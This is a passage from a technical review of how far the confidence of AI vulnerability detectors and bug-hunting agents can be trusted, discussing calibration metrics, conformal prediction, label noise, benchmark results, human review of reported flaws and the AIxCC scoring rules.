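All these methods fit past outcomes. If the code changes afterwards, Gillis and Trappenberg warn, a corrected model can still be confidently wrong.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of labels with a guarantee instead of a corrected probability. It works on top of any model and adds almost no computation, though it needs its own calibration set. For each of the n cases in that set, one computes how badly the model did on the true label:

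s_i = 1 − p(y_i|x_i).

For the set to include the true label at least 90% of the time, one sorts these values from smallest to largest and uses the value at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. With 99 functions, that is the 90th smallest. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new function includes every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3, because one minus that probability is then at most 0.7.

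A function with a 95% probability of being vulnerable gets the set "vulnerable". One at 60% gets both labels, because 0.6 and 0.4 both exceed the 0.3 that a label needs. The method cannot exclude either label at the chosen error rate, which is a good reason to defer the case to a person or a further test. With a very accurate model, a label might need a probability of 0.6 instead. A function at 55% would then get an empty set, which also calls for a closer look.

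The guarantee holds if the new function is exchangeable with the 99 in the calibration set, meaning that the order in which the 100 arrived carries no information. Its value of s is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true label is in the set. This is true however bad the model is, because a bad model produces more sets with both labels. The guarantee may not hold if the new function comes from a different project or a later year.

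The 90% guarantee is an average over all functions, so coverage can be much lower for a particular kind of function. If fewer than 10% of functions are vulnerable, a system that always answered "clean" would meet the guarantee and miss every flaw. One remedy is to compute a separate cut-off for each label, using only calibration cases with that label. The guarantee then applies to vulnerable functions as a group, though not to any individual function, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99 labelled vulnerable functions.

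Conformal prediction's guarantee applies to all predictions taken together, so the error rate can be higher among those a team would act on. Suppose the guarantee is 90%, and 800 of 1,000 functions get both labels while 200 get only one. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so all 100 allowed errors could fall among the other 200 functions, making half of those predictions wrong. A separate technique, certified thresholds, is meant to limit the error rate among accepted predictions.

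### Three yardsticks

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and it is the figure that Guo and colleagues reported. One sorts the n predictions into M bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and computes

ECE = Σ (|B_m|/n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m, acc(B_m) the share of them that are correct and conf(B_m) their average confidence. The result depends on the bins. Suppose 50 predictions at 81% are correct 90% of the time and 50 at 89% are correct 80% of the time. In one bin from 80% to 90%, average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the ECE is zero. With two narrower bins it is 9 percentage points.

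The Brier score is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome:

BS = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)².

A lower Brier score is better, and calculating it requires no bins. If a group of functions is vulnerable with frequency r and the model gives each one probability p, the expected score is (p − r)² + r(1 − r). This is lowest when p = r, so a model scores best by predicting the true frequency. The second term depends only on r, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare. For example, if 1% of functions are vulnerable, a model that gives every function a 1% probability has an expected score of 0.0099, which looks excellent even though the model can't distinguish vulnerable functions from safe ones.

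The area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) measures how well a confidence score works for selective prediction, in which a model decides only the cases where its confidence is high enough and defers the rest. The curve plots the accuracy of the remaining predictions against the share rejected, starting with the least confident. The area under it is the average accuracy over all rejection rates. It rises when errors have lower confidence than correct predictions, but also when the model is more accurate overall. Because it is an average, it can hide low accuracy at the rejection rate a team actually uses.

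The two invented models from the first section show how much the results of these measures can differ. The first model gave 50 functions, 30 of them vulnerable, about a 99% probability of being vulnerable, and gave 50 clean functions about 1%. The second gave all 100 functions 30%. The AUARC in the table is calculated on the assumption that the first model's 20 false alarms are its least confident predictions.

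| Yardstick | First model | Second model | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 19 percentage points | 0 | second |
| Brier score | 0.196 | 0.210 | first, narrowly |
| AUARC | 0.98 | 0.70 | first |

### Why a correction can leave decisions unchanged

Coverage is the share of cases that a model decides itself. Suppose a team has enough reviewers for 40% of its functions, so the system accepts the 60% of predictions with the highest confidence. Rathnasuriya and Yang explain that correcting the confidence scores with a strictly increasing function f does not change which predictions are accepted. For any two predictions, f(s_i) > f(s_j) exactly when s_i > s_j, so the order stays the same and the top 60% contains the same errors. This is true at every level of coverage, so the AUARC does not change either, even if the ECE falls from 20 points to 1.

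The argument does not apply to a fixed numerical threshold. If the system accepts every prediction scored above 0.90, lowering a score from 0.98 to 0.88 sends that prediction to a reviewer. Isotonic regression is also an exception because it creates ties, and the system then needs another rule to choose among the tied predictions.

Correction can also change which predictions are most confident when a team corrects the probability of "vulnerable" and then recomputes the confidence. Suppose one function has a logit of 2 ("vulnerable" at 88%) and another has a logit of −1 ("clean" at 73%). Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −2 changes the logits to 0 and −3. The first prediction is now at 50% and the second is "clean" at 95%, so their order of confidence has reversed. Temperature scaling cannot reverse the order when there are two labels, but it can when there are more.

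### A comparison of 29 methods

*UncertaintyZoo* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) collected 29 uncertainty measures in one software package and tested them on the Devign functions. It used CodeBERT, a code model fine-tuned for the task, and ChatGLM3, a general language model used without fine-tuning. Methods that need repeated samples used ten. It also calculated the correlation between each measure and whether the prediction was correct, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

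Wu and colleagues conclude that measures based on token probabilities work well for fine-tuned classifiers. The highest correlation on CodeBERT was 0.953 in absolute value, for average probability, which they describe as a comparison with the true labels. With two labels, a prediction is correct exactly when the true label gets more than half the probability, so a strong correlation is almost inevitable. Nobody can compute such a measure for a new function, because its true label is unknown. The "token impossibility score" has the same correlation with the opposite sign and appears to be the same quantity reversed.

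Measures that need no labels did far worse. On CodeBERT, entropy had a correlation of 0.127 with correctness, which explains less than 2% of the variation. The correlations for the highest probability and the margin both had a magnitude of 0.106, because the two measures are equivalent when there are only two labels. The correlations for Monte Carlo dropout variance (0.049) and mutual information (−0.004) were not distinguishable from zero, so ten times the computation did not help here. On ChatGLM3, entropy had a correlation of 0.185, and none of the methods that vary the prompt or examine the model's reasoning gave a statistically significant result.

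The ranking among the most confident predictions may still be useful even when the correlation over all predictions is weak. Wu and colleagues did not report how accuracy changed as they rejected uncertain predictions, which would have tested this directly.

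## Can the confidence of vulnerability detectors be trusted?

Rathnasuriya and Yang rejected each detector's least confident predictions and measured the accuracy of the rest, a test that Wu and colleagues left out. They used the same Devign functions and fine-tuned seven models on 21,854 of them: three small ones (CodeBERT, RoBERTa and GraphCodeBERT) and four language models with 3 or 7 billion parameters (StarCoder, CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder). For each model they computed 13 uncertainty signals, from the highest class probability to the disagreement within a deep ensemble. They fitted temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression on another 2,732 functions, and took all their measurements on a final 2,732.

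### Detectors that are often wrong

The seven models labelled between 59.6% and 64.3% of the test functions correctly. Rathnasuriya and Yang write that 54% of the functions in Devign are vulnerable, but the accuracy, precision and recall they report for the four larger models are possible only if about 46% of the test functions are vulnerable. They probably swapped the two class counts. If so, labelling every function "clean" would give an accuracy of 54%, which is 10 percentage points below that of the best detector.

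StarCoder found only 40% of the vulnerable functions. Its figures imply that about 40% of the functions it labelled "clean" were vulnerable, compared with 46% of all functions, so a "clean" label from StarCoder is only weak evidence that a function is safe. Correcting the model's confidence can bring the average to about 60%, which is how often the model is right, but it cannot reduce the share of "clean" functions that are vulnerable.

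Before any correction, the expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 1.79% to 48.65% across models and signals. It was often high for entropy and mutual information, which are not probabilities of being right. For CodeBERT, mutual information had a Brier score of 0.367, which matches the model's error rate of 36.7%. The two match when every prediction has a confidence of 100%, because the squared error is then 0 for each correct prediction and 1 for each wrong one. The ensemble's members disagreed so little that subtracting their disagreement from 1 gave almost every prediction a confidence near 100%.

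The highest class probability is a fairer test, because people do read it as a probability. The table compares its Brier score with that of a constant, which gives every prediction the model's average accuracy as its confidence. The constant's scores are calculated from the accuracies. The captions of the paper's two tables of Brier scores seem to be swapped, so the table here uses the values that match the paper's text.

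| Detector | Accuracy | Largest gap in any bin, uncorrected | Brier score, uncorrected | Brier score, best correction | Brier score of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 63.3% | 24.1 points | 0.244 | 0.217 | 0.232 |
| RoBERTa | 62.0% | 19.0 points | 0.230 | 0.224 | 0.236 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 64.3% | 25.3 points | 0.240 | 0.217 | 0.230 |
| StarCoder | 59.7% | 13.1 points | 0.238 | 0.234 | 0.241 |
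| DeepSeek-Coder | 59.6% | 4.0 points | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 61.5% | 11.7 points | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.237 |
| CodeLlama | 62.5% | 8.2 points | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0.234 |

Before correction, the confidence of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT was worse than a constant that gives every prediction the same chance of being right. After correction, all seven detectors beat the constant, but by at most 0.015. DeepSeek-Coder was the least accurate detector, yet its uncorrected probabilities were close to calibrated, with no bin off by more than 4 points.

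Deep ensembles did not help every model. One of the 13 signals is the share of an ensemble's members that vote for the winning label. For CodeBERT, its largest gap in any bin was 3.7 points, compared with 24.1 for the highest class probability. For DeepSeek-Coder, the vote did worse, with a largest gap of 17.3 points compared with 4.0 for the highest class probability. Rathnasuriya and Yang conclude that no signal is reliable for all models and tasks, so a team has to test each signal on the model it plans to use.

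### What correction changes

Platt scaling often reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to between 0.4% and 8.6%, and isotonic regression often reduced it to between 0.9% and 4.2%. Isotonic regression cut the ECE for CodeBERT's entropy from 12.9% to 2.2%. But CodeBERT's area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC) stayed near 0.754, because these corrections either keep the predictions in the same order or create ties.

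Deferring predictions at random would give CodeBERT an AUARC of 0.633, the same as its accuracy. If every error had lower confidence than every correct prediction, the AUARC would be about 0.92. CodeBERT's confidence achieves about two-fifths of the possible improvement over random deferral. That is enough to help a team choose what to review first, but many errors remain among the predictions it would accept. Rathnasuriya and Yang also found that the benefit of rejecting more predictions levelled off and became erratic at high rejection rates. A team that accepts only the most confident 5% of the test functions keeps 137 predictions, so a few errors among them can noticeably change the accuracy.

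Temperature scaling sometimes increased the expected calibration error, for example from 14.6% to 20.3% for CodeBERT's highest class probability. Rathnasuriya and Yang attribute such failures to errors that differ between kinds of code, which a single temperature cannot correct. Their version of the method may also contribute, because it divides the confidence score instead of the logit. This lowers every score in the same proportion, including those that were already accurate.

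An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose 900 predictions have a confidence of 60% and are right 60% of the time, while 100 have a confidence of 99.9% and are right 70% of the time. The ECE is 3 points. Fitting penalises very confident errors so heavily that the 100 predictions raise the temperature to about 1.14. This lowers their confidence to 88%, but also lowers that of the other 900 to 53%, and the ECE rises to about 8 points. The increase for CodeBERT is therefore weak evidence against ordinary temperature scaling.

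Isotonic regression can give a large group of predictions (a bucket) the same corrected score, a different problem that Rathnasuriya and Yang call bucket collapse. Suppose that after correction, 200 predictions have 80% confidence, 500 have 65% and 300 have 55%, and that reviewers can check 600 of the 1,000. The system must accept the other 400, so it takes the 200 at 80% and has to choose 200 more from the 500 tied at 65%. A fixed threshold is no safer. If the threshold is 64% and next month's correction lowers the score of those 500 from 65% to 63%, they all go to the reviewers at once.

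Some of the ranking lost in these ties may have been meaningless, but chance can hide a real difference in accuracy when the calibration set is small. A team can keep the corrected probabilities and use the original scores to rank the tied predictions.

The most extreme case came from a second task, in which the same seven models sorted 33,822 functions from a programming-contest site into "no defect" and three kinds of defect. Isotonic regression cut the ECE of CodeBERT's mutual information from 72.13% to 0.10%. The largest gap in any bin was also 0.10 points, which suggests that nearly all the predictions had ended up in one bin. After correction, the AUARC for mutual information was between 0.772 and 0.843 across the seven models. Their accuracies ranged from 76% to 85%, so random deferral would have done about as well, and the corrected signal gave little information beyond each model's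 average accuracy.

### Evidence from defect prediction

*Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 older types of classifier, such as decision trees and logistic regression, on 36 public datasets. It compared the predicted probability of a defect (any bug, whether or not an attacker could use it) with the actual frequency of defects. These classifiers receive measurements of the code, such as its size and how often programmers have changed it, rather than the code itself.

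The average calibration error ranged from 10 percentage points for a type of random forest to 30 for naive Bayes. Classifiers that ranked defective code better tended to have lower calibration errors, but the correlation was only −0.26. Calibration error alone did not reveal that the decision tree was usually very confident when it was wrong. Its calibration error was one of the lower ones, at 19.5 points, but it had the worst log loss of the 16 classifiers. Log loss penalises confident errors severely, and most of the tree's probabilities were close to 0 or 1.

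Peng and colleagues also trained classifiers on one project and tested them on another, which Rathnasuriya and Yang did not do. In PROMISE, a collection of 15 datasets, higher average confidence correlated with lower calibration error when the training and test data came from the same project (−0.21), but with higher error when they came from different projects (0.23). In another collection, 15 of the 45 relationships examined changed direction, but in a third collection only 2 did. A team that has seen high confidence accompany low calibration error in its own past data therefore cannot assume the same of a new project.

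Both studies found that a model can rank cases well and still give bad probabilities, and that a signal's usefulness depends on the model and the data. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across whole datasets, which do not show whether the less confident predictions within a dataset are more often wrong. The experiment on Devign does show this, but for only two projects.

Outside software, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that language models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well on tasks such as general-knowledge questions and school mathematics, although the ECE was high. The detectors tested on Devign were also poorly calibrated, but their confidence separated correct predictions from incorrect ones much less well.

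### Wrong labels

All of these results depend on labels, which are often wrong in vulnerability data. Researchers usually find the commit that fixed a CVE and label the earlier versions of the functions it changed as vulnerable, without inspecting each function. *Improving Data Curation of Software Vulnerability Patches through Uncertainty Quantification* (Chen, Zhao and Damevski, 2024) cites a study of 6,628 CVEs in which only 67% had a link to a patch and 33% of those links were wrong, so only 45% of the CVEs had a correct link. Some links lead to related code instead of the fix. Even the right commit may include changes unrelated to the flaw, so some harmless functions are labeled vulnerable. Vulnerable functions are also labeled clean until someone finds their flaws.

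A model trained on such labels learns to predict the label, which is not always the truth. Suppose a share α of harmless functions have the label "vulnerable", and a share β of vulnerable functions have the label "clean", whatever the code looks like. Among functions with a true probability p of being vulnerable, the share with the label "vulnerable" is

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Suppose 20% of safe functions are mislabeled as vulnerable and 10% of vulnerable functions are mislabeled as safe. A model that has learned these labels perfectly scores each function by its probability of being labeled vulnerable. Functions with a 5% chance of being vulnerable then get a score of 23.5%, and functions with a 95% chance get 86.5%. If the test labels contain the same errors, the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero and the model looks perfectly calibrated. Platt scaling and isotonic regression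 cannot correct the scores either, because they assume the labels in the calibration set are correct.

Solving the formula for p gives p = (q − α)/(1 − α − β), but a team can estimate α and β only by having experts check a sample of functions by hand. The ranking is more reliable than the probabilities, since q still rises with p as long as α and β add up to less than 1. However, the ranking may also be wrong if some kinds of code are mislabeled more often than others. For example, if large clean-up commits often include a security fix, a model may learn to treat the code that programmers tidy up as vulnerable.

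Wrong labels can also make a well-calibrated detector look overconfident. If 10% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect detector with 100% confidence in every answer would appear overconfident by 10 points. Recalibrating it on data with the same rate of wrong labels would wrongly lower its confidence to 90%. On Devign, an unknown share of the measured errors may therefore be label errors.

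Chen and colleagues tested whether uncertainty can help researchers choose better training data. Their model, trained on hand-checked patches, predicts whether a commit is a security patch. It estimates epistemic uncertainty from the disagreement between five networks, and aleatoric uncertainty from an extra output in each network that predicts how noisy a patch is. They select patches with high epistemic uncertainty, from which a model should learn most, and reject those that also have high aleatoric uncertainty.

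They used this rule to select training data from Big-Vul, a large collection, for LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.843 when it was trained on all the data. Training on the selected 40% gave 0.872 and took 56% less time, while training on a random 40% gave 0.823.

Uncertainty therefore helped to find useful examples, but this does not show that it can find wrong labels. To degrade their data, Chen and colleagues added noise to the model's inputs and left the labels unchanged. They say they did not separate uncertainty caused by the inputs from uncertainty caused by the labels. Their estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty also overlapped somewhat. Enlarging the training set from 80% to 100% of the available data reduced epistemic uncertainty by 9.3%, as it should, but also reduced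 aleatoric uncertainty by 3.5%.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A detector can also label a vulnerable function correctly because of something unrelated to the flaw, such as a variable name that is common in vulnerable code. *UntrustVul* (Nguyen Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the detector LineVul correctly labelled a function as vulnerable with 99% confidence. The flaw is on line 7, where the program opens a file without checking that the path leads to the intended file. Line 7 contributed 8% to the prediction, while line 5, which prints an error message and never runs in the same call as line 7, contributed 27%.

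By the usual metrics, this is a correct prediction made with high confidence. But a programmer who relies on the highlighted lines may change the error message and leave the flaw in place. The detector may also miss the same flaw in a function without such a message.

Nguyen Tung and colleagues call a correct "vulnerable" prediction trustworthy only if the lines the detector highlights overlap enough with the lines that programmers changed to fix the flaw. The number of lines in both sets, divided by the number in either, must exceed 0.5. By this standard, between 64% and 93% of the correct predictions were untrustworthy, depending on the detector and dataset. The standard is strict, and fixes often change lines that have nothing to do with the flaw. The methods that highlight lines can also misidentify the lines a model relied on. The share of correct predictions made for the wrong reasons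 could therefore be lower than these figures.

Low confidence did not reliably identify untrustworthy predictions when Nguyen Tung and colleagues compared four detectors on Big-Vul. It performed worse than chance for three of the detectors, scoring 0.31 or 0.32 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, and slightly better than chance for the fourth, at 0.60.

The UntrustVul tool judges a prediction by its highlighted lines rather than its confidence. It first compares each line with lines from past vulnerabilities. If a line looks harmless, it traces the program's logic and data to see whether the line leads to a more suspicious one. If most of the highlighted lines are neither suspicious nor connected to a suspicious line, the tool gives the prediction a low trust score. The check takes 1 to 1.5 seconds per function.

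The UntrustVul paper's summary reports F1 scores of 82% to 94% for spotting untrustworthy predictions, based on 155,000 predictions. In its detailed results, the scores range from 78% to 92%, and the listed predictions add up to about 110,000. High F1 scores are also easy to achieve when most cases are positive. For LineVul on Big-Vul, 81% of the predictions were untrustworthy, so flagging every prediction would give an F1 of about 90%, while UntrustVul scored 86%. The tool is still more useful than flagging everything, because it caught 77% of the untrustworthy predictions and left 83% of the trustworthy ones unflagged.

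The tool checks only predictions of "vulnerable", and the study included only correct ones. It offers no protection against false-safe errors.

### Benchmarks that flatter detectors

If a detector relies on incidental patterns, it will do well on test data that share those patterns and badly elsewhere. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu et al., 2024) demonstrated this with a new dataset called PrimeVul, which uses stricter labelling rules, removes duplicate functions, and has test code that is newer than the training code. A 7-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 68% on Big-Vul but 3% on PrimeVul.

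Later measurements gave similar results. Nguyen Tung and colleagues trained three models on Big-Vul and tested them on two other collections. CodeBERT's F1 was 0.38 on Big-Vul, 0.28 on a newer collection called MegaVul, and 0.09 on SARD, a US government collection of test programs. GraphCodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.38 on Big-Vul to 0.02 on SARD. Even results on the same collection can differ greatly. On Big-Vul, Chen and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.843 for LineVul, more than twice the 0.38 for CodeBERT, the model on which LineVul is built. The experimental set-ups differed, so neither figure reliably predicts how the detector would do on a company's own code.

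Part of the loss may be avoidable. Nguyen Tung and colleagues added dead code (irrelevant lines that never run) to the training code and retrained the models to teach them to ignore such lines. On SARD, the F1 of a third model, UniXcoder, rose from 0.14 to 0.59, though an earlier method had already reached 0.56. CodeBERT improved only from 0.09 to 0.15 and GraphCodeBERT from 0.02 to 0.04.

These results limit what one can conclude from the Devign experiment, whose functions come from only two projects, FFmpeg and the emulator QEMU. Rathnasuriya and Yang corrected and tested the scores on data from the same collection, with nearly equal numbers of vulnerable and clean functions. The low calibration errors they found after correction therefore apply to familiar code at an unrealistic base rate.

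None of the experiment's four metrics separates false-safe errors from false alarms. The AUARC, for example, would be the same whether most of the errors in an accepted set were false-safe errors or false alarms. The largest models had 7 billion parameters, so the experiment also provides little evidence about the much larger models that now search whole programs for flaws. Evidence is also limited on the security of code that language models write. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that most earlier work tested whether a model's confidence matches how often its code works, not how often it is secure.

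## How sure can one be of a vulnerability reported by an AI agent?

Unlike the detectors in the previous section, which label one function at a time, a language-model agent searches a whole code base, opening files and running programs, and reports its findings in prose. A typical report describes where the flaw is and what an attacker could do with it, rates its severity, and may propose a fix. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right, and the quality of the writing does not show which are wrong.

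### Confidence that a model states in words

The simplest check is to ask the agent how sure it is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this stated confidence and the model's token probabilities are not interchangeable, because a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other. Users see the stated confidence. Token probabilities are a poor replacement for it in a long report because, as *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (Huang, Datla and colleagues, 2025) explains, no small group of tokens decides whether several sentences of prose are correct.

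Recent models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Guessing at random and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, despite being one of the newer models, had the worst score, 0.367.

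Claude Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly, so stating 76% every time would have scored 0.182. Its stated confidence scored 0.08 better than that constant, whereas the detectors tested on Devign improved on theirs by at most 0.015. But a quarter of the questions were designed to be unanswerable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given day. A model can easily improve its score by recognising such questions and stating 25%, whereas a plausible but mistaken bug report has no comparable sign that it is wrong.

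*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) is much less favourable, calling stated confidence "systematically uninformative" and citing earlier research on seven leading models. It suggests that a model's internal signals contain information about its errors, but that this information is lost when the model states its confidence as a number. This disagreement is a reason for a team to measure stated confidence on the kind of question it will ask.

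### Stated confidence on security questions

*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* comes closest to doing this for security. Three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, wrote 36,000 Python programs for 100 tasks in which security mistakes are easy to make. Each model then estimated the probability that its own program was secure. A program counted as secure only if automatic tests showed that it worked and that no test attack succeeded.

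Only 12% to 15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure, but its stated confidence averaged about 60%. About a third (34%) of its programs were insecure despite a stated confidence of at least 80%. All three models were overconfident. Token probabilities were worse, because those from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash gave nearly every insecure program a score above 80%.

Asking GPT-4o-mini to list possible weaknesses before giving a number reduced its calibration error to below 0.1 when the model ran with high randomness. However, its Brier score was then 0.12, slightly worse than the 0.11 it would have scored by stating 12% for every program. Its estimates had become more pessimistic, but this does not show that it could pick out the secure programs.

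Part of the overconfidence comes from the prompt, which told the models to assume that the program worked, whereas the tests counted every broken program as insecure. Suppose half of all programs work and 60% of those are secure. The right answer is then 60%, but only 30% of programs pass the tests, so even a perfect answer would look overconfident by 30 percentage points. The study also reports two different sets of calibration errors for the same programs, such as 0.46 and 0.41 for GPT-4o-mini, so the exact figures need caution.

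The models' calibration was worse on a harder task, repairing known flaws in real projects. GPT-4o-mini's calibration error rose from 0.41 to 0.70, Gemini-2.0-Flash's from 0.16 to 0.72 and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 0.24 to 0.73. Between 70% and 83% of the repairs, depending on the model, failed despite a stated confidence of at least 80%.

These models judged code they had written themselves, and two of the three are much weaker than the models that now search for flaws. The study therefore doesn't show how often a bug report is right when an agent calls it 90% certain. A team can measure this by recording each report's stated confidence and what reviewers concluded. With 100 reviewed reports at 90%, the measured share of correct reports would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

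### What human reviewers confirmed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports the results of such a review, though for severity ratings instead of stated probabilities. The company used its model Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026, the model had reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202.

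| Reviewers' conclusion | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |
| Real, but less severe | 493 | 28.1% |
| Not a valid finding | 165 | 9.4% |

A "high or critical" rating from this model was therefore good evidence that a flaw existed, but much weaker evidence that it was serious. Nearly a third of the real flaws were less severe than the model had estimated. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* reports that contractors had agreed with the model's severity rating for 89% of a separate set of 198 findings, so the level of agreement evidently depends on which findings people review.

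The 90.6% share of valid findings comes from 1,752 reports, so chance alone could shift it by only about 1.4 percentage points in either direction. Selection could shift it much further, because Anthropic does not explain how it chose the reports to review. If reviewers started with the most convincing ones, the remaining 4,450 will contain more mistakes. Anthropic projects that the scan has already found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws by applying the 62.4% rate from the reviewed reports to all 6,202, which assumes that the unreviewed reports are similar to the reviewed ones.

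Even less is known about the 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low. The eWeek article *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* reports that Anthropic's public dashboard listed 1,726 confirmed findings of all severities, which leaves only about 140 outside the high and critical group. The confirmed findings were 7.5% of the 23,019 total, but most of the rest had not yet been reviewed.

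Outsiders cannot check these figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks readers to trust it. Anthropic had already said that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users, and it promises more once patches are in wide use. That is a good reason for delay, but until then the only source for the confirmation rate is the company that sells the model. Schneier on Security also cites independent tests of similar models, in which one model found nearly every real flaw but also reported plausible but false ones in code already repaired.

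Mistaken reports take up the time of software maintainers, many of them volunteers. Anthropic writes that maintainers face a flood of low-quality, machine-written bug reports, and that some asked it to send its own more slowly. Before reporting some findings, Anthropic or an outside firm reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity and looks for an existing fix. But Anthropic sent most reports without these checks, because some maintainers asked to receive findings directly. Anthropic counts 1,129 such reports, out of 1,596 disclosures according to eWeek, which cites the dashboard.

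### A test that reproduces the flaw

Reproducing a flaw means running the software and observing that it does what the report claims, such as crashing on a certain input. Unlike a confidence score, this evidence does not depend on the model's own assessment. How much the test result should change one's confidence in the report depends on how often the test succeeds when the flaw is real and how often it appears to succeed when there is no flaw.

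As an invented example, suppose that 30% of an agent's findings are real, and that the test reproduces 60% of real flaws but wrongly succeeds on 1% of false ones. Of 1,000 findings, 300 are real and 700 are not. The test succeeds on 180 of the real findings and 7 of the false ones, so a finding has a 180/187, or 96%, chance of being real if the test succeeds. The test fails on the other 813 findings, of which 120 are real, so a finding still has a 15% chance of being real if the test fails.

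In general, if π is the chance before the test, s the success rate on real flaws and f the false-success rate, then

Pr(real | success) = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Pr(real | failure) = π(1 − s) / (π(1 − s) + (1 − π)(1 − f)).

A successful test multiplies the odds by s/f, here 60. A failed test multiplies them by (1 − s)/(1 − f), about 0.4, so it is far weaker evidence and does not clear the code. With the 5% blocking threshold from the earlier gate example, a finding at 15% would still justify blocking the change.

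The table keeps the 60% success rate on real flaws and varies the other two numbers.

| Chance before the test | False-success rate | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 99.8% | 78% |
| 30% | 1% | 96% | 15% |
| 30% | 10% | 72% | 16% |
| 2% | 1% | 55% | 0.8% |

If nine in ten of an agent's findings are real, as in Anthropic's reviewed sample, a finding is probably real even if nobody manages to reproduce it. But if only 2% are real, a finding has only about a 50% chance of being real even after a successful test.

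A 60% success rate at reproducing real vulnerabilities is realistic for an AI agent. *FORGE* (Shaikh, 2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that tries to reproduce published vulnerabilities in small applications built for the purpose. The system reproduced 409 of 603, or 68%. An earlier system, CVE-GENIE, rebuilt the original software and reproduced 51% of 841 vulnerabilities. Both worked from published information about known flaws, so an agent testing its own new finding may well do worse.

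The false-success rate is harder to establish because FORGE's 603 cases were all real vulnerabilities, so they cannot show how often it would "reproduce" a flaw that does not exist. This could happen because an agent also writes the test application, and might build a weakness into it or replace a component with an imitation. FORGE checks for two kinds of imitation, which are missing imports of the vulnerable package and fake services. A second language model then judges whether each attempt worked. Shaikh audited 91 of these judgements and found that the recorded evidence fully supported 92% of them.

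Repeated attempts make false successes more likely. If each attempt on a false finding has an independent 1% chance of appearing to succeed, the chance of at least one false success in 50 attempts is 39%. Suppose those 50 attempts also raise the success rate on real flaws to 90%. A finding with a 30% initial probability of being real rises only to about 49% after a success, compared with 96% after a success on a single attempt. FORGE judges every step an agent takes and keeps the highest result, so one mistaken judgement is enough to produce a false success. A fresh run of the final test guards against this, as does running the test on a repaired version of the software, where it should fail.

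Repeated test failures are weaker evidence against a reported vulnerability than they seem, because they may share a cause. Three independent failures would lower the probability that the vulnerability is real from 30% to about 3%. But if the test fails each time because the software won't build, the second and third failures add no evidence.

### How a competition scored wrong findings

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), run by the US defence research agency DARPA, made reproduction a condition of scoring, so reporting a flaw earned nothing by itself. In its final in August 2025, systems from seven teams searched 53 software projects for about 143 hours without human help. Under the rules published by AIxCC (2025), a team earned up to 2 points for an input that made the program crash repeatably and up to 6 for a patch that fixed a flaw. Both values fell by half over the time allowed.

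The rules multiplied a team's points on each project by

1 − (1 − r)⁴,

where r is the share of its counted submissions that were accurate. Crashes that the organisers could not reproduce counted as inaccurate, as did patches that failed to build or failed to fix anything. Repeated proofs of the same flaw did not count either way. At 90% accuracy the loss is 0.01% of the points, at 50% it is 6%, and at 40% it is 13%.

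This scoring rule penalizes isolated mistakes only mildly. A team with 10 accurate submissions worth 40 points and no wrong ones would lose about 0.003 points for one wrong submission, while a new proof can earn 2. The team therefore gains on average by submitting anything with more than about a 1 in 700 chance of being right. If it already had 10 wrong submissions, it would need a chance of about 18%. A maintainer who has to read each report by hand would set a much higher threshold than either.

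Even so, accuracy decided second place. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that, before penalties, the company Theori had 227.0 points and Trail of Bits had 220.0. Theori then lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, behind Trail of Bits. The winner, Team Atlanta, lost only 0.4 of its 393 points, and DARPA credits it with the highest rate of accurate submissions.

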